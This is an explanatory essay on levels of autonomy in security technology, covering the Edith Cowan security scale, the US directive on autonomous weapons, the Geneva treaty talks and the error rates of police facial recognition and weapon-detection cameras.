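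This could mislead a buyer. Suppose a contract allows products up to level 9 because the buyer wants the guards to learn, at least afterwards, what the system has done. A level 8 product would satisfy the contract but could leave the guards uninformed. The buyer would do better to write the requirement to inform the guards into the contract.

Level 8 also doesn't fit the guide's definition of the semi-autonomous band, where it is placed. Coole and colleagues define a semi-autonomous system as one in which a person is involved in some of the decision-making and has "some direct control". At level 8, the person can request information but has no control over the action. The level belongs with level 10, whose entry in the acting column is nearly the same.

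The order of the lower bands is doubtful too. The guide defines integrated security as devices and services that communicate to perform advanced functions in at least an automated manner. By that definition every integrated system is automated, yet the integrated band is below the automated one. Integration concerns how well devices are connected, which is separate from how much they do without a person. The depot's cameras, gates and alarms could share one network while the guard still approved every action.

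A more important conflict is over whether automated systems make decisions. The guide defines automation as carrying out pre-set tasks "without decisions being made during operations", but at levels 5 and 6, the automated band, the system "performs decision making". The conflict arises partly because the Edith Cowan team changed the wording of the NASA table, where the computer at these levels performs "ranking tasks", meaning it puts the available options in order. Replacing ranking with decision making made the automated levels sound more independent.

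The contradiction disappears if "decision making" at levels 5 and 6 means only applying rules that people wrote beforehand. The guide gives some support for this reading, since it counts even an infrared sensor's threshold check as "deciding", although the check involves no choice in Frost's sense. However, the same phrase appears at levels 7 to 10, where the systems are supposed to make real choices, and the table has no separate term for those.

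As a result, the scale cannot reliably distinguish systems that follow a script from systems that make choices. For example, an infrared sensor wired directly to a steel shutter, with no switch to stop it, would meet the description of level 8 in the acting column because it acts automatically and allows no human interaction. But it would only be following a simple script, and would drop the shutter on a lost child just as it would on a burglar. The descriptions of levels 9 and 10 don't mention coping with unexpected events either, so an inspector using the table alone would not test for that ability.

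Level 11 combines two unrelated requirements, authority and a kind of mind. The system chooses, plans, carries out and reviews its own missions. It must also have theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and feel, and use "artificial consciousness" to take in information. An organisation can give or withhold this authority by changing the system's permissions, but it cannot make the system conscious that way.

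The combination leaves a gap in the scale. Suppose the depot's software notices that goods keep disappearing from the loading bay, assigns two cameras to watch it and later reviews whether the thefts stopped. The software has set and reviewed its own mission, which no level below 11 includes. But nobody would have to conclude that it was conscious, and a security manager would have no way to check. If level 11 described only who sets the mission, the manager could check whether the software met the definition by looking at its permissions and logs. The choice of mission would also fit better in a separate column for every level, since software could propose a new mission and still wait for a person to approve it.

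### The 2021 forecast five years later

Coole and colleagues thought that levels of autonomy in security technology were unlikely to change considerably in the next ten years. They explained in the executive summary that security depends on context, including people's intentions, and that machines would probably be unable to interpret context until the age of quantum computing. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers can. They expected quantum computing to be the main driver of AI's progress to level 11, but did not explain in the summary how faster calculation would help a machine understand what an intruder intends.

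Others in the industry were more optimistic. The Security Industry Association's *Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Physical Security* (2021), published six months after the guide, predicted that connected processes could provide "predictive and preemptive security without human intervention". Staff would spend less time watching and identifying and more time managing responses.

The 2021 summary's claim that interpreting context would require quantum computing has turned out to be wrong. Large language models, which run on ordinary computers, can now interpret context from many kinds of record. The University of Technology Sydney's *CASPER AI* (2025) describes a cyber security assistant, Context-Aware Security Policy Enforcement and Response, that uses them to combine information from identity systems, staff records, travel and expense data, and network logs. The assistant looks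 for anomalies that may point to an outside attack or to an employee misusing access. A launch announcement is weak evidence of the assistant's accuracy, but it does show that engineers are attempting the task without quantum computers.

At the depot, similar software could connect the figure on the fence with a reported power fault and an electrician whose pass has not been used that night. A 2021 video system that recognised only "person climbing" would have treated her as an intruder. ASIS International has changed its tone since it released the guide. In 2025, its *How AI is Impacting the Security Industry* called generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models, "one of the most significant technology inflection points in history".

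The forecast about levels has done better, at least for fences, cameras and guards. Convergint's web page *The path to intelligent security* describes how one after-hours break-in would be handled at each level of the company's own five-level scale. Convergint says most organisations start at the first level, where the equipment detects an event and operators check manually whether it is real. The company installs security systems and sells the upgrades, so it has an interest in making its customers seem behind. But Monahan, a security professional, had made a similar point from the buyer's side. Briscoe, writing for ASIS International about a survey of security trends for 2025, reports that Monahan expected useful AI products soon but was "not quite convinced" by those on sale.

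Equipment for responding to intruders is changing faster. In January 2026 Deborah Evans, one of the guide's three authors, discussed drones and robots on a podcast from ASIAL, an Australian industry association. The episode description, *Drones, Robotics & Counter-UAS*, presents them as moving from a niche to the mainstream of security work and the war in Ukraine as driving rapid innovation. This is evidence of wider use, but it doesn't establish that the machines act with less human approval, because a company can buy many drones and still have a pilot fly each one.

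Cyber security has moved further up the scale because software can act on a network without motors or guards. A maturity model from the Cloud Security Alliance runs from manual operations to delegation. At its middle level, AI helps with research but is "not trusted to make good decisions". At the next level, specialised agents receive specific tasks and decisions. The model presents delegated decisions as a practical step, whereas the experts of 2021 saw little capacity for them, but it does not show how many companies have reached each level.

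The technical capacity of security systems has therefore risen faster than their authorised level. Coole and colleagues had also predicted that political, social and legal factors would hold back the use of AI, and these factors explain the slow change in perimeter security much better than the lack of a quantum computer does. A depot owner may have software that can tell an electrician from a thief and still want a guard to approve locking the gates, because the owner is liable if someone gets hurt.

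AI agents also don't fit the link that the scale makes between intelligence and authority. An agent that plans an investigation from scratch writes its own script, but if it must ask permission before every step, the acting column puts it at level 3, the same as simple software that proposes locking a gate. A single level would either overstate the agent's authority or understate its ability.

One response is to return to something like NASA's practice of grading each function. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for teams that use AI agents, has a separate row for each security workflow, showing how much autonomy the agent has, who is accountable for it and when the permission expires. An agent could then block a suspicious login at once, subject to an override, but wait for approval before shutting down a server that a hospital depends on.

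## Levels of autonomy in weapons

The United States grades weapons mainly by who or what selects the target, which is one part of the deciding stage. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) sets out the categories. It replaced the 2012 directive and covers weapons from design to use in battle.

### Who selects the target

| Category | Who selects the target | What a person can do once the weapon is active | Senior approval |
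|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies, and may be nothing | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end the attack | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the particular target or specific group of targets, and autonomous if it can select targets itself once activated. Operator-supervised weapons can do this, so they are a subset of autonomous weapons rather than a third category.

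A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, track them, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact. The operator approves the target but not necessarily the moment of firing. For example, a bus could pull up beside an army truck after the operator has marked the truck as a target but before the weapon fires.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A crew that fired the same missile towards a busy road could not rely on only those targets being in view. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile, which an inspector cannot determine by examining it.

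Supervision also covers a wide range of arrangements. An operator-supervised weapon must let a person end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon that gives the supervisor time to veto an attack before it starts would meet that standard, and one that lets the supervisor override it after the first shots might too. The directive sets no minimum number of seconds for the supervisor to react.

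"Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning on the Edith Cowan scale, where it describes a system that acts without waiting for a person. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapon is closer to level 3, where a person must approve an action before the system takes it. A security manager who is offered a "semi-autonomous" drone interceptor should ask whether a person chooses its targets.

The meaning of "autonomous" also varies. By Frost's test, a machine that follows a script is only automated. A weapon that attacks any radar transmitter it detects follows a very short script, yet under its directive the Pentagon classes it as autonomous because no operator chose that particular radar. This is sensible for a rule about killing, since a simple weapon can hit the wrong target as easily as a sophisticated one. But the directive does not apply to mines, which also strike whatever sets them off, or to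 cyber weapons, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

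They have to verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator. They also look for a legal review, tests against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The Edith Cowan scale has no equivalent of those checks.

A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. This rule is easier to apply to a missile that stays the same for ten years than to a drone whose maker updates its recognition software every week, because someone has to judge whether each update is substantial.

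The Department of Defense exempts weapons from the senior review in four cases. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode. The second is an operator-supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed vessel or vehicle against attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers. The third is an operator-supervised weapon that protects deployed drones or uncrewed vessels. The fourth is an autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might mean jamming a drone's radio.

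The exemption for staffed bases and crewed ships is justified because a sailor cannot approve each shot against twenty incoming missiles, and the crew will die if the defence fails. Exempt weapons may select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets, but that includes crewed aircraft.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify, because it does not require the attack to be fast or overwhelming and the vessel has no crew to protect. An armed drone boat could sail close to an enemy harbour and fire on boats that approached it while a supervisor watched from far away. Its designers might argue that it needed no senior review.

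The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The waiver removes the requirement that three senior officials review and approve the weapon, but the duties to carry out a legal review and preserve human judgment still apply.

The directive requires mistaken attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still performs its mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

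### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of weapons in all three categories to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not define the phrase. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes the omission as deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations had explained in 2016 that the appropriate level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

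The phrase allows people to exercise judgment during planning, before anyone launches the weapon, and does not require constant control. A commander might study a stretch of sea, confirm that it holds no fishing boats, and release a weapon that picks its own targets there for ten minutes. That could involve more judgment than an officer uses to approve 200 targets in an hour, at 18 seconds each.

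The standard is flexible enough to cover both a ship's gun and a swarm of drones. But that flexibility also means that nobody outside the review can tell whether a weapon meets the standard, and two honest reviewers could disagree without either being wrong. Just Security points out that "meaningful human control", the phrase many supporters of a treaty prefer, has the same weakness.

The UK Ministry of Defence uses a spectrum of five levels, from human operation to a high degree of autonomy. A drone that becomes able to navigate, avoid obstacles and track vehicles without help moves up a scale like this, but under the American categories it remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator picks the target. The British approach is useful to an engineer who wants to know how much work is left for the crew, though a lawyer investigating a strike would still have to ask who selected the target.

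### When an approved target scatters

The American distinction depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class, such as all tanks of a certain model, does not.

Just Security tests this definition with a hard case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. May the swarm now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

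Whether the drones are selecting their own targets should depend on how they recognise the tanks. If a reconnaissance aircraft tracked each tank continuously, the drones are still attacking the vehicles that the operator selected. If the drones lost sight of the tanks and are searching for anything with the right shape, they are attacking a class of target and have begun to select targets themselves.

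The area can be large, because a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes before the launch. The formation could therefore be spread over a circle of about 314 square kilometres when the drones take off. Suppose ten approved tanks are hiding there, along with two of the same model that friendly troops have captured. If four drones each pick a different tank at random, the probability that at least one of them attacks a captured tank is about 58%.

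A commander could reduce the danger by confining the swarm to a small area for a short time. The directive supports this by requiring a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to stop or ask for more input. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drones cannot ask, so they would have to stop. But limits on time and area would not help the drones identify the tanks if the formation scattered within that area.

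Under this classification, a swarm that attacks only the selected formation needs no senior review, but one that searches for replacements generally does. Commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon in ways that go beyond the exemptions. Just Security adds that if the swarm breaks the laws of war during the search, it is unclear how far the commander who approved the original formation would be responsible. The simplest fix would be for the Pentagon to add a rule that approval of a group lapses when the weapon can no longer tell the group's members from similar vehicles.

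### What weapons can do and what their users allow

Weapons have been technically able to select targets for more than thirty years. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Some newer weapons have operated with less autonomy than their technology allows. The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700, drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack. By that account, the drones are capable of working as operator-supervised autonomous weapons but are authorised only for semi-autonomous use. The evidence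 comes from the manufacturer, and a change of orders might be enough to move the drones to the higher level of autonomy.

The Switchblade 600, a flying munition from AeroVironment, shows a narrower gap between what a weapon can do and how operators use it. Earlier versions could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, but operators mostly piloted them until the final dive. The weapon would still have been semi-autonomous if the software had flown more of the route, because a person had chosen the target.

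When a drone loses its link to an operator, outside observers have difficulty determining how autonomous its strike was. In 2021 a United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. Because the drones could attack without a data connection to an operator, some analysts concluded that they had been fully autonomous. Their manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that an operator performs the precision strikes.

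The missing connection doesn't show whether software chose the targets or an operator chose them before the link dropped. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, shows that the second is possible. According to Just Security, operators selected the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course, pick out targets and explode on impact even after losing the signal.

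The Russian V2U is a better candidate for an autonomous weapon in use. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine's description is informative because it had access to the battlefield, but it is not neutral because Ukraine is at war with Russia. Reports that the drone can select its own targets also do not establish that it did so in any particular strike.

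Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it knows of no report to the contrary. The directive's text supports a weaker conclusion, because it gives such weapons a route to approval and does not require the Pentagon to announce the results. The Pentagon has not directly denied deploying them, and at least one project, Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

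### Anthropic, the White House and the directive

A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if software did most of the work of finding its target. Suppose a language model searches drone footage and proposes forty targets, and an officer approves them. The missiles count as semi-autonomous because they attack only targets a person selected. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so its categories may not reflect how much the model contributed. The company Scale AI uses "agentic warfare" to mean AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation, and it is unclear which category such software fits.

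This kind of use was part of a dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) reports that Claude was the first commercial language model allowed to run on classified networks. Anthropic then questioned Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran. The two sides also disagreed over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

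The administration called Anthropic a "supply chain risk", cancelled its federal contracts and began switching to other suppliers. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In March a judge granted it a preliminary injunction, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, and the litigation was continuing in June.

The disagreement was over who may set the authorised level. A supplier that forbids certain uses can keep a system below the level that government rules would permit. The Pentagon's technology chief objected that it was undemocratic for a company to limit military use like this. The objection is serious because voters cannot remove a company's directors. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a public rule as vague as "appropriate levels" gives a cautious supplier little to rely on except its own contract.

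On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. It orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, though it allows limited waivers. The memorandum names no company, but Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg there was "no other interpretation" than that it was a response to the Anthropic dispute.

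The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. It may have issued a replacement without publicity, but the latest known version is from January 2023. Unless a later one exists, the categories, exemptions, double review and waiver in the 2023 version remain in force.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field many more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Despite the command's name, its mission concerns "unmanned capabilities", which need not be autonomous, since a pilot on the ground can fly an unmanned aircraft by hand. However, more drones will make it harder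 to find an operator for each one, which gives commanders a reason to authorise a higher level of autonomy.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts certain weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. A group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), whose subtitle questions whether the result was "consensus without agreement". Human Rights Watch judged the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

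Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject.

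That support did not produce a mandate for a treaty. The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The agreement left open whether the instrument would be legally binding (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

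The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the campaign's count, which includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. Still, a large majority of the convention's members appear to have been willing to negotiate.

The best argument for a treaty is that commanders who use autonomous weapons may be unable to make the judgments the laws of war require. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, and they cannot do either without knowing the target. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit.

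The proposed bans on "killer robots" would cover only some autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the United Nations and the ICRC want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons designed to target people. A naval gun that shoots down missiles over open sea would probably remain legal. Supporters of the bans also say that a weapon is easier to restrict before armies depend on it.

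Opponents of a treaty reasonably argue that it would add little protection and that loose wording could outlaw useful defences. Russia contends that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST. For example, existing law may already forbid an attack in which a commander releases a weapon with no idea what it will hit.

Differences in wording make it difficult to say which weapons count as autonomous. A United Nations definition covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A Swiss news report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. The second description could include an American semi-autonomous missile, because an operator chooses its target but the missile may determine when to strike.

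Checking compliance would be even harder. If the same Altius can wait for approval on one mission and attack without it on the next, an inspector who examines the drone learns little about how its owner uses it. This is a strong objection to a ban on the technical capacity to select targets, and a weaker one to rules on use, especially if states had to record who selected each target. A government could still falsify or withhold those records.

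The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing. The law does not state how much a commander must know about a target before releasing the weapon, and governments disagree about this. Voluntary guidelines could narrow the disagreement, but states could ignore them.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, calls it a "significant achievement" but accepts that the glass may look half empty. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Because the consensus rule will apply, a single government will still be able to block a binding protocol in 2028.

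## Surveillance systems that identify people and threats

Software connected to an unarmed street camera can pick out a person for armed police to stop. The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether a human or the system chooses the target, and that distinction therefore matters for cameras too.

### From recording to sending officers

Take a railway station with forty cameras. Its managers can hand over the work to machines in four steps.

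| Step | What the machine takes over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Capturing and storing pictures | Watch, interpret, decide and respond |
| Alerts | Choosing which pictures staff look at | Judge whether the alert is real, and respond |
| Identification | Proposing who somebody is | Compare the two faces and decide whether to stop the person |
| Sending officers | Passing the alert and location straight to a patrol | Decide what to do on arrival |

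At the second step, software might flag a person on the tracks or an object shaped like a gun. Coole and colleagues expect such tools to reduce operators' fatigue and direct their attention to where it is most needed. However, staff look less at the pictures the software has not flagged, so when the software misses something, they can easily miss it too.

Live facial recognition follows a standard sequence in British policing, which the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) sets out for a pilot at London stations. An authorising officer approves the operation, and the force selects a watchlist of people to look for. As passengers walk by, software turns each clear face into a numerical description, called a template, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. If the similarity score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer or a trained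 member of staff and shows them both pictures. That person decides whether to approach the passenger. The policy forbids any action based on an alert alone.

The decision to stop someone is therefore at level 3 of the Edith Cowan scale, which requires approval before action. But nobody checks the decision to ignore someone whose score falls below the threshold.

With a handheld face scanner, a police officer chooses whose face to scan, whereas a fixed camera scans everyone who passes. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld scanners. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that officers can scan people without their consent. Officers may also choose people unfairly, and better matching software would not remove that risk.

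### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alerts

Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The surveillance software finds 90% of true matches, so it raises 9 correct alerts and misses one wanted person. It also wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100 people. Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct.

False alerts outnumber correct ones because the base rate, the share of wanted people in the crowd, is so low. There are about 10,000 innocent passengers for each wanted person, so wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces more alerts than correctly flagging most of the wanted people.

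Human review helps a great deal but may not be enough. If reviewers reject 90% of the false alerts and keep 95% of the true ones, about 10 false alerts and 8.55 true ones remain on average. So about 46% of the people officers approach are on the list, even though the software and the reviewers are each right at least 90% of the time.

*WA Police facial recognition*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, uses a similar example with one suspect in the crowd and concludes that a police intervention triggered by an alert has a 99% probability of targeting an innocent person. That figure is right for alerts but too high for interventions, because it doesn't account for officers comparing the pictures before they intervene. With the reviewers described above, the probability would be about 91%, which is still alarming.

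Police can also raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 80% of wanted people but wrongly matches just one innocent person in 100,000. The station would then get 8 correct alerts and 1 false one. Compared with the original setting, police would miss one more wanted person, but about 99 fewer passengers would trigger a false alert. A setting looser than the original might find 95% of wanted people and wrongly match 0.5% of innocent people, which would add 400 false alerts and find, on average, only 0.5 more wanted people.

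A police force can accept a looser setting if its officers only ask people for their names than if they arrive with guns drawn. The best setting also depends on the place. According to the British Transport Police, a busier area may increase both misses and false alerts, so error rates measured in a quiet hall may not apply at rush hour.

### What police forces have recorded

Recent police systems have produced far fewer false alerts than the example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments of live facial recognition between 6 January and 16 October, all with a minimum threshold of 0.64. The threshold is a similarity score and does not mean a 64% chance that the faces match. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the arrests and false alerts for the year to September 2025, and Jacques's *LFR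 helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025) gives the total number of alerts for the same year. The Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports the results of a five-month trial that ended in October 2026.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 962 |
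| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,880 | 17 | About 1,500 |
| Western Australia Police, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 122 |

The London log for 2026 adds up to one confirmed false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces. At that rate, the imaginary station would have a false alert every two or three days instead of 100 a day, and about 96% of its alerts would be correct before anyone reviewed them. The log also has about 60 alerts that officers did not confirm or that nobody classified. Even if all of them were wrong, fewer than 3% of the alerts in the log would be false.

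These results also show that the usual benchmark is weak. The suggested limit in the British Transport Police policy is that false alerts should not exceed 0.1% of the people scanned. If the Metropolitan Police had only just met that standard in 2026, they would have had about 4,600 false alerts and fewer than 3,000 true ones. A limit on the share of alerts that are false would protect passers-by better.

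The threshold probably did more than the reviewers to prevent mistaken stops. In the year to September 2025, the London system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. Human review therefore screened out at most 40% of the false alerts, compared with 90% in the example, though ten cases are too few to establish a rate.

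EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) points out that the nine errors in the Australian trial were 0.00065% of scans but 3.1% of alerts. The share of scans is a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert, while officers need the share of alerts to judge how far to trust one. Police announcements tend to lead with the share of scans. The Australian police did not specify how many of the 122 arrests followed directly from an alert.

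The base rate matters even when the software is very accurate. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces in their pilot, and the only alert was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Yet the error rate per face was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's. In November 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tried the technology on travellers at the Welsh port of Holyhead, again with a threshold of 0.64. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces, two interventions and no false alerts.

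None of these totals includes misses. The pilot at London stations may have found nobody because nobody on the list passed the cameras, or because the software failed to recognise those who did. To measure misses, the British Transport Police put volunteers from their own staff on a test watchlist and count how often the system detects them. The method is sound, but volunteers who know where the camera is may be easier to recognise than a wanted person wearing a hat.

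Even a correct match may not justify an arrest. About half of the London alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. Watchlists include people officers only want to check, such as sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by facial recognition in London in the year to September 2025 were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) quotes the police force's view that the imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was so small. Whether that is right depends on the proportion of people passing the cameras who were Black. If the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about 1% of the time in a crowd that was 40% Black, and about 5% of the time in one that was half Black. The force's conclusion is therefore reasonable only if Black people made up around half of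 the crowd or more. Because the sample is small, more cases are needed before concluding that the system is fair.

Shaun Thompson, who was wrongly identified in February 2024, told the BBC that the officers who stopped him were "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and Big Brother Watch took the Metropolitan Police to court over its use of live facial recognition and lost, according to the force's announcement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

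### Searches after a crime

Police also use facial recognition on recorded pictures, where human checks seem weaker. In Britain, investigators can compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Software that wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million would still return about 19 wrong matches per search.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. An investigator with no leads benefits from a longer list of names, but a wrong match can harm the person named. This is a reason not to give the people who use the results sole control over the match threshold.

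In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales found that some investigators did not know they had to corroborate a facial recognition match before acting on it, because a match is only a lead. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, also reports that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. When a live camera misidentifies someone, the mistake is usually discovered within minutes because the person is present and can show identification. After a database search, officers may go to an innocent person's home days later with an arrest already planned.

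### The snack bag in Baltimore County

Cameras used to detect weapons have a similar problem with base rates, because very few of the objects people carry around a school are guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice, with an empty crisp packet in his pocket. Omnilert software connected to the school's cameras flagged a possible gun. Police arrived with their weapons drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

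People had checked the alert before the police came. Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, failed to catch the false alarm and passed it on to the school district's safety team. The district's security department then examined the alert, correctly concluded that there was no weapon and cancelled it.

The school's principal did not know that the security department had cancelled the alert, and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school. He called the local precinct for support. No one in this chain was required to confirm that the alert was still active before armed officers set out.

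Anyone who hears of a possible gun at a school, and does not hear that it was a false alarm, has good reason to call for help, so the principal's mistake may have had little to do with automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine. The fault lay in having two routes to the police, only one of which went through the people who had seen that there was no gun. The district could fix this by sending every cancellation to everyone who received the original alert, and by having whoever calls the police check the alert's status first.

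Omnilert and the district's superintendent both said afterwards that the system had worked as intended. This is defensible if "the system" means only the software that raises an alert for people to review, but plainly false if it means the whole process from camera to handcuffing, which is what a student has to worry about. A level of autonomy assigned to the detector alone would have left out the part of that process that was dangerous.

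### Two people have to confirm

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of these failures in remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by features such as their faces. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

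The rule does not cover biometric verification, such as checking an employee's face after she taps her card. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. These are the fields in which a wrong match can lead to someone being detained, so national exemptions could remove much of the protection. The Act separately bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack.

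The two-person rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reviewers judge each alert. In the station example, one reviewer leaves about 10 false alerts and 8.55 true ones. If a second, equally good reviewer makes independent mistakes, about 1 false alert and 8.1 true ones remain, so the share of correct alerts rises from 46% to 89%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the share stays at 46%. Results with real reviewers will fall between these two cases, because the same lookalike can fool both reviewers and both are prone to automation bias.

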